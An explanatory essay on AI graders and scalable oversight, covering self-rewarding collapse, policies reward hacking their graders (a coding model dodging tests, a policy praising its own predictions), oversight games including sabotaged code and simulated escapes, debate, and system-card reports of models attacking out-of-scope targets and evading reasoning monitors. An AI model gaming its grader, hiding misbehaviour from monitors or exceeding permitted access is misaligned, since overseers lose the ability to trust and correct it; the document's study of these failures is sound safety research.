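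The two sides are compatible, because a reward model can know as much as the policy without sharing its pretraining. A larger model from another family might do so, though Raychev and colleagues' results on size come from a single family. A direct test would train the same policy separately with two equally capable reward models, only one of which shares its base, and have people or automatic tests check the results. Until someone runs this test, it is probably safest to keep a grader from another family out of training and use it as a check. *Llama 2* used GPT-4 in this way. Its final policy had a smaller lead over ChatGPT when GPT-4 judged the responses than when its own reward models did, but it still won more than 60% of GPT-4's comparisons.

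### Models trained on their own verdicts

A policy can also supply its own reward, so that the grader and the policy are the same model. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) rewarded a model for giving the answer that most of its attempts agreed on. At first this worked about as well as training on known answers. With more training, the model learned to give consistent answers instead of correct ones, and its performance could collapse completely.

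*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward drives the probability of the model's most common answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right. If a model answers one question correctly 60% of the time, training raises that to 100%. If it answers another correctly 30% of the time but gives the same wrong answer 50% of the time, training lowers its accuracy to zero. Average accuracy across the two questions still rises, from 45% to 50%. Rewarding a model's most common answer therefore helps as long as that answer is usually right, but it cannot correct the model on questions where that answer is wrong.

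In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model judged its own solutions by answering questions about them. Accuracy rose strongly and then levelled off. When training continued far beyond that point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that it would itself approve. Putting the known answer into the grading prompt for 10% of the questions, or even 1%, prevented the collapse. Surprisingly few were needed, possibly because once a policy fools the grader on nearly all the other questions, their rewards are all alike and give little signal, so the questions graded with known answers have a disproportionate influence.

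Separating the reward from the current policy also seems to help. *Co-rewarding* (2025) takes the reward from a different view of the data, or from a model other than the current policy, and reports stable training where simpler self-rewarding methods often collapsed. Self-grading can therefore improve a model early on, especially where checking is easier than solving, but a developer needs outside evidence to know when it has stopped helping.

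### Where tests, proofs and references help

Automatic tests, proof checkers and known answers can provide a reward that does not depend on a model's judgement. Polished writing does not raise the score, and two answers get different scores only when they differ in what is being checked. If every answer in a group passes, the scores still give no training signal, but the remedy is to use harder questions.

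Such checks can have gaps too. In *Kevin*, a stronger model also got around the tests by rewriting the easy parts of a program and leaving the part that most needed improvement to a standard library. The team then gave no reward to any program that called the library's ready-made functions. A proof checker leaves much less room for tricks because it accepts only valid steps, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

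A grader with a reference answer does not have to solve the problem, but a persuasive answer may still mislead it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a policy that learned to predict how software would respond to an action. Although the grader could compare each prediction with the real response, the policy could raise its score by adding praise for its own prediction. The team based part of the reward on fixed rules that this praise could not influence, and extracted the prediction from the surrounding text before grading it.

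Essays, advice and research plans can rarely be checked completely, but a developer can compare the reward with gold labels on a sample of answers throughout training. If the reward rises while the sampled answers get worse, the developer should stop training. Stopping prevents further damage but doesn't fix the grader's weakness, so the model can exploit it again in the next round of training.

Repairing the grader requires new labels on the current policy's answers. Meta collected human preferences in weekly batches, and before each round of training it gathered fresh ones on answers from the latest version of Llama 2, because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on answers unlike those it was trained on. In the worked example above, such a batch would contain the 14.3% of answers with errors that the grader had missed, but the new labels help only if the labelers can see those errors.

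## Using models to supervise other models

Where people cannot see the errors that a grader misses, developers use other models to check answers or to help people check them. This approach is called scalable oversight. If a model grader loses discrimination in this setting, a wrong answer may pass unnoticed.

### The argument for concern

The argument has three premises: people cannot check much of the advanced work that models do, the most capable graders available often come from the company that made the model being graded, and such graders share some of that model's errors. Therefore, a grader's approval of that model's work is weaker evidence of quality than the grader's accuracy on other models' answers suggests.

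Human checking is limited partly by volume. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (two configurations of one model), experts read hundreds of transcripts, while the targeted tests produced tens of thousands. Some work is also hard to judge however much time people have. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many of the important "fuzzy" tasks in AI safety research are hard to supervise. The disagreements among the TASTE researchers are an example.

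However, checking work is often easier than producing it. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, describes a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart, where the best earlier bound was 240. A mathematician who could never have found the proof can still follow it line by line, because each step either follows from the earlier ones or does not. But a research plan may fail because of something missing from it, which reading line by line will not reveal. The premise is therefore weak for mathematics and much of programming, and stronger for plans and advice.

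Developers grade with their own models partly for convenience and probably also to avoid sending an unreleased model's answers to a competitor. They could use another company's model instead. On the general capability index in OpenAI's announcement, OpenAI's new model, Astra, scored 61.2 and three Claude models scored between 62.1 and 65.7, so by that measure OpenAI could have found an outside grader at least as capable as Astra.

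The evidence for shared errors is good, but it does not distinguish same-company graders from others clearly enough to support the argument. Switching to another company's grader would help somewhat, but the 2026 comparisons suggest that many shared errors would remain.

### What an approval is worth

The strength of an approval as evidence is the grader's true-positive rate divided by its false-acceptance rate. The odds that an answer is right after the grader passes it are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. In all of these invented cases, the grader passes 90% of right answers.

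| Policy's accuracy | False-acceptance rate | Strength of an approval | Approved answers that are right | Undetected errors per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 4.5 | 94.7% | 40 |
| 80% | 35% | 2.6 | 91.1% | 70 |
| 98% | 50% | 1.8 | 98.9% | 10 |

If a developer measures the 20% rate on unrelated models but the rate for the related policy being graded is 35%, nearly twice as many errors will go undetected as the developer expects. The best reply to this concern is in the last row, where the grader has become much less informative but far fewer errors get through because the policy makes so few.

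However, this reply relies almost entirely on the policy's record of being right 98% of the time for its confidence in the last case. A grader that passed every right answer and 90% of wrong ones would also pass 98% of the answers from a policy that was right only 80% of the time. The reply therefore holds only if the accuracy figure comes from tests, known answers or some other source independent of the grader.

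The total number of undetected errors may also rise if use of a model grows faster than its error rate falls. At a constant rate, a model that makes ten undetected errors in 1,000 tasks will make 100 in 10,000. These errors also matter more if the model repeats the same mistake throughout a project, since later work then builds on it.

### Overseeing a more capable model

How much a weaker model can supervise a stronger one depends on the task. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with four games between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. They had many models play both roles and gave each model an Elo rating for each role. With ratings $E_G$ for the overseer and $E_H$ for the opponent, the overseer wins with probability

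$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

They compared these ratings with each model's general Elo on Chatbot Arena. At a gap of 400 points, voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time. The last column below shows the estimated success rate of oversight across such a gap, with the best number of intermediate overseers.

| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
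|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers find the hidden killer | Helps both sides, villagers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge picks the right side | Helps the judge, not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Inspector spots sabotaged code | Helps both sides, the saboteur more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Monitor stops a simulated escape | Helps the monitor, not the opponent | 9.4% |

Debate's estimated success rate is far higher than the others, but a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. The estimate therefore implies that the judge has almost no useful discrimination at this gap.

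Backdoor Code is the closest of the four to ordinary grading, and its details are more encouraging than the 10% figure suggests. The opponent had to alter a program so that it still passed its original tests but failed on a chosen input, without alerting the inspector. Even the strongest opponents hardly exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest inspectors, which supports the idea that checking is easier than producing. Stronger opponents won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to escape notice. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that stronger policies' unintentional mistakes are harder to spot. However, the backdoors were often obvious to people, so any differences in subtlety may have been too small to affect detection.

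Engels and colleagues then asked whether a chain of overseers could bridge a larger gap. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step must succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product

$$p_{\text{win}}(n) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} p(G_j, H_j),$$

where $G_j$ and $H_j$ are the two sides' ratings at step $j$. The more steps there are, the smaller the gap at each one and the more chances to fail. The table applies the formula to a general gap of 500 points, assuming that a point of general ability adds a point of skill in both roles. Its rows differ in how far the task favours the overseer over an equally able opponent.

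| Overseer's advantage | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 3.7% | 2.1% |
| 200 points | 15.1% | 18.4% | 16.4% |
| 500 points | 50.0% | 65.3% | 66.3% |

When models are supervised through a chain of earlier models, adding steps makes supervision worse if the task gives the overseer no advantage, and considerably better if it gives a large one. Whether this approach will work therefore depends heavily on whether the work is easier to check than to produce.

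Multiplying the steps' success rates treats the steps as independent, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between them could compound or reduce errors. This has a limited effect when each step is reliable. Two steps that each succeed 90% of the time both succeed 81% of the time if they are independent, and between 80% and 90% of the time whatever the dependence. Errors shared by the overseer and the model it checks do more damage within a step, because the overseer is less likely to catch them. The Elo formula cannot represent this because it gives a model one rating as overseer, regardless of whose work it checks. Comparing the observed win rates for pairs of models from the same family with the formula's predictions would show whether shared lineage made oversight harder.

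These results also come from models prompted to deceive. Honest mistakes should be easier for an overseer to catch because the policy does not try to hide them, although training against a grader can favour mistakes that look convincing.

### Debate and written critiques

A grader reading a long answer may miss a flaw because it focused on other parts. A critique points out the doubtful step, so the grader only has to judge that step. In the prime-number problem, a note that both people might pick 2 would probably have stopped Qwen2.5-72B from accepting GPT-4o's wrong answer.

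Suppose a grader alone catches 60 of 100 wrong answers. Of the 40 it misses, 25 are oversights it would recognise if someone pointed them out, and 15 rest on a false belief it shares with the policy. A critic that finds the flaw in 80% of the oversights raises the number caught from 60 to 80. If the critic holds the same false belief, it won't object to the other 15. In a closely related group of models, the split might be 10 oversights and 30 errors from shared beliefs, and the same critic would then raise the number caught only to 68. Critiques therefore help least with errors from shared beliefs, the kind the same-lineage claim is about.

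Critic models also object to right answers. If the grader in the first example normally passes 85% of right answers and accepts a tenth of false objections, it passes 76.5% with critiques. Its balanced accuracy still rises, from 0.725 to 0.783. If it accepted more than about 24% of false objections, the critiques would lower its balanced accuracy. A developer testing critiques should measure both the extra errors found and the right answers rejected, because counting only the extra errors found makes any persistent critic look useful.

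Debate adds an opponent that can answer false objections. Two models argue for opposite answers over several rounds, and a judge reads the transcript. Khan et al. and Kenton et al. tested this in 2024. Engels et al. summarise that early work as showing that a judge could become more accurate by interacting with a stronger model, but note that the experiments covered only a few models. Their own 2025 experiment used three rounds and compared many judges. More capable judges did better on three of four question sets, while more capable debaters had no advantage. On the fourth set, BoolQ, ability made little difference for judges or debaters.

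One of the three sets, TruthfulQA, consists of questions designed to elicit common human falsehoods from models, so it comes close to testing for errors that everyone involved might share. Stronger judges do better on it, which is encouraging but weak evidence, because the set dates from 2021 and later models may have learned its answers in training. Reading-comprehension debates test a different problem. The judge cannot see the text under discussion, so the debaters supply missing information, and the judge has no false belief to overcome.

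Debate offers some protection even when the models are related, because one debater has to attack an answer it would otherwise have accepted, and searching for an argument may reveal the flaw. But if both debaters and the judge share a misconception, the debater assigned to the true answer must defend a claim it believes is false, while its opponent argues for one the judge already finds plausible. The debate may then make the judge more confident in the wrong verdict. Engels and colleagues mention a related limitation, that models may argue some positions better than others regardless of which are true.

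The best protection in such a case is evidence that the judge can check, such as a quotation, a calculation or the output of a test. A debater from another company is more likely to know where to find it. The debates on LLMBar raised weak graders only to about the level of a strong partner, which suggests that this extra knowledge matters more than the arguing. A more direct experiment would collect questions that every model in one family gets wrong, then compare debates within the family with debates that include one outside model.

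### How laboratories grade their own models

Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that, at the model's release, OpenAI called it the company's first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. Axios does not identify the supervising models. OpenAI's earlier models are the obvious candidates, and if they supervised the training, the concern about lineage applies directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists grading during reinforcement learning among the areas in which the company improved the model's alignment.

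According to the system card, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using a simulator in place of real tools. To check how realistic the simulation was, it had GPT-5.6 Sol guess which of two trajectories was real. The grader picked Astra's simulated trajectory as real 42.6% of the time, where random guessing would give 50%. A figure near 50% could mean either that the simulation is realistic or that the grader discriminates poorly. Adding some deliberately unrealistic trajectories would show how much the grader can detect.

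A monitor then flagged 34 of Astra's trajectories for serious misbehaviour and 73 of Sol's. This comparison is fair only if the monitor misses the same share of both models' misbehaviour. The monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than earlier models' did. If the two models had misbehaved equally often and the monitor had caught 80% of Sol's cases, these counts would mean it caught only 37% of Astra's. A drop that large seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, particularly as Astra also did better on tests that look at actions. In one of these tests, Sol mounted a substantial attack on a forbidden target in 55.4% of its runs, compared with none of Astra's. But the size of the improvement remains uncertain without gold labels for a sample of both models' trajectories.

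Comparisons between companies can also depend on the grader. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to grade the Claude models' answers on HealthBench Professional, which tests how well models help clinicians, and describes this as the benchmark's intended procedure. Astra's corrected score is 64.7 out of 100, which is 3.8 points above the best Claude model's 60.9. In the study by Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5 overrated its own answers to health questions by more than that, 4.6 points. Favouritism seems to weaken from one version of a model to the next, so GPT-5.4 may treat Astra quite fairly. Still, Astra's lead would be more convincing if a grader from a third company reproduced it.

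For its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic ran a check of this kind by regrading a sample of answers with GPT-5. Both graders used the same prompt, but Claude seemed to put more weight than GPT-5 on whether paired answers matched in substance and quality of presentation. Such a disagreement does not show which grader is right, but people can use it to choose which cases to read.

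Anthropic also tests its models for leniency towards one another. The grader scores a transcript of unacceptable behaviour, such as misleading output or unauthorised actions, which the prompt attributes either to Claude or to another company's model. Mythos 5.1 scored the same transcripts about 0.1 points out of 10 more favourably when they were attributed to Claude. It was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, the smaller models Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 showed measurable favouritism, while Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 showed a marginal bias of less than 0.2 points. These figures show no steady rise in leniency with capability.

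The test measures only the effect of the label, which is probably the smaller part of the problem. If a grader misses a fault because it would have made the same mistake, it misses it under both labels, and the measured bias is zero. In an earlier comparison, medical graders favoured their own answers even when the names were hidden. To detect shared blind spots, Anthropic would need to collect transcripts with known faults from Claude and from other models, equally hard to judge, and compare how many faults the grader misses in each set.

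A uniform bonus of 0.1 points would also have little effect on training. When all the answers in a group come from the same policy, each gets the same bonus, and subtracting the group's average removes it. The bonus matters when a grader compares models from different companies or applies a fixed pass mark. Shared blind spots do not cancel, since they raise the scores of some answers but not others.

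Outside evaluators have found problems that internal tests missed. Anthropic reports that external evaluators caught recent incidents that its own evaluations did not, including one in which a model read files outside its test environment. Anthropic's automated audit used two investigator models to run about 4,100 investigations per model, but included few very long tasks or scenarios with several agents. The UK's AI Security Institute saw Astra attack out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 simulated security tasks whose instructions did not mention internet access. With an explicit prohibition, the number fell to 2 of 500. In both cases, the outside evaluators used different scenarios as well as different graders, so the results are better evidence that varied tests help than that graders share errors.

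Successive system cards cannot show whether graders are losing discrimination. OpenAI warns that its graders, policies and datasets change, and that readers should generally not compare scores across cards. Testing the moving-answer claim would require published results from the crossed test described earlier.

### Research with and without a measurable outcome

Automated safety research has done well where a score shows whether an idea worked. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents develop training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure that public benchmarks measure, including deception, sycophancy and susceptibility to jailbreaks. The agents had to improve scores on several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general ability.

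For a human baseline, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours to devise methods for the same benchmarks. The best automated methods beat theirs. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the safety gap and the researchers closed 20%. Part of this advantage comes from the study's design, because the agents could test and revise their methods repeatedly, while the researchers submitted theirs without that feedback. Giving the agents human ideas as a starting point did not improve their results.

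Repeated testing against a benchmark can select methods that exploit its weaknesses, just as training can exploit a grader's. The team therefore checked the best methods on a held-out benchmark, in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements held in all three. They are therefore unlikely to come from exploiting weaknesses specific to the original benchmark, though the checks could miss a flaw shared by the original and held-out tests, for instance if the same kind of model graded both.

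Wen, Qiu and colleagues report a similar success in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Their agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and revised their approach, and they outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Here too, experiments can show which ideas work, so nobody has to predict this from a written proposal.

TASTE tests models on that prediction, and they did poorly. Agents can make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas if each trial uses few resources and gives a clear result. They cannot do this when judging whether a benchmark captures the kind of deception that matters, or whether an argument that a model is safe leaves out an important case. Someone still has to decide how far to trust a deception score, which is harder than lowering it.

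*Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes how this could go wrong even if no agent sabotages the work. In this scenario, the research looks compelling but contains systematic errors that neither people nor agents spot, so the developer wrongly concludes that the next model is safe. If the agents had failed to find any solution, the developer would at least know. A wrong conclusion is more likely if the agents share errors, because a second agent reviewing the work would confirm the first one's mistake.

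Developers can replace some of this judgement with measurement. They could take finished research reports, insert known flaws such as a missing control or a conclusion stronger than the data allow, and count how many flaws each grader finds and how many sound reports it rejects. The inserted flaws would provide gold labels for work that otherwise has none, and developers could use them to compare graders from the same family as the model that wrote the report with graders from other families. The flaws would have to come from people or from several unrelated models, because a single model can only insert flaws it can identify.
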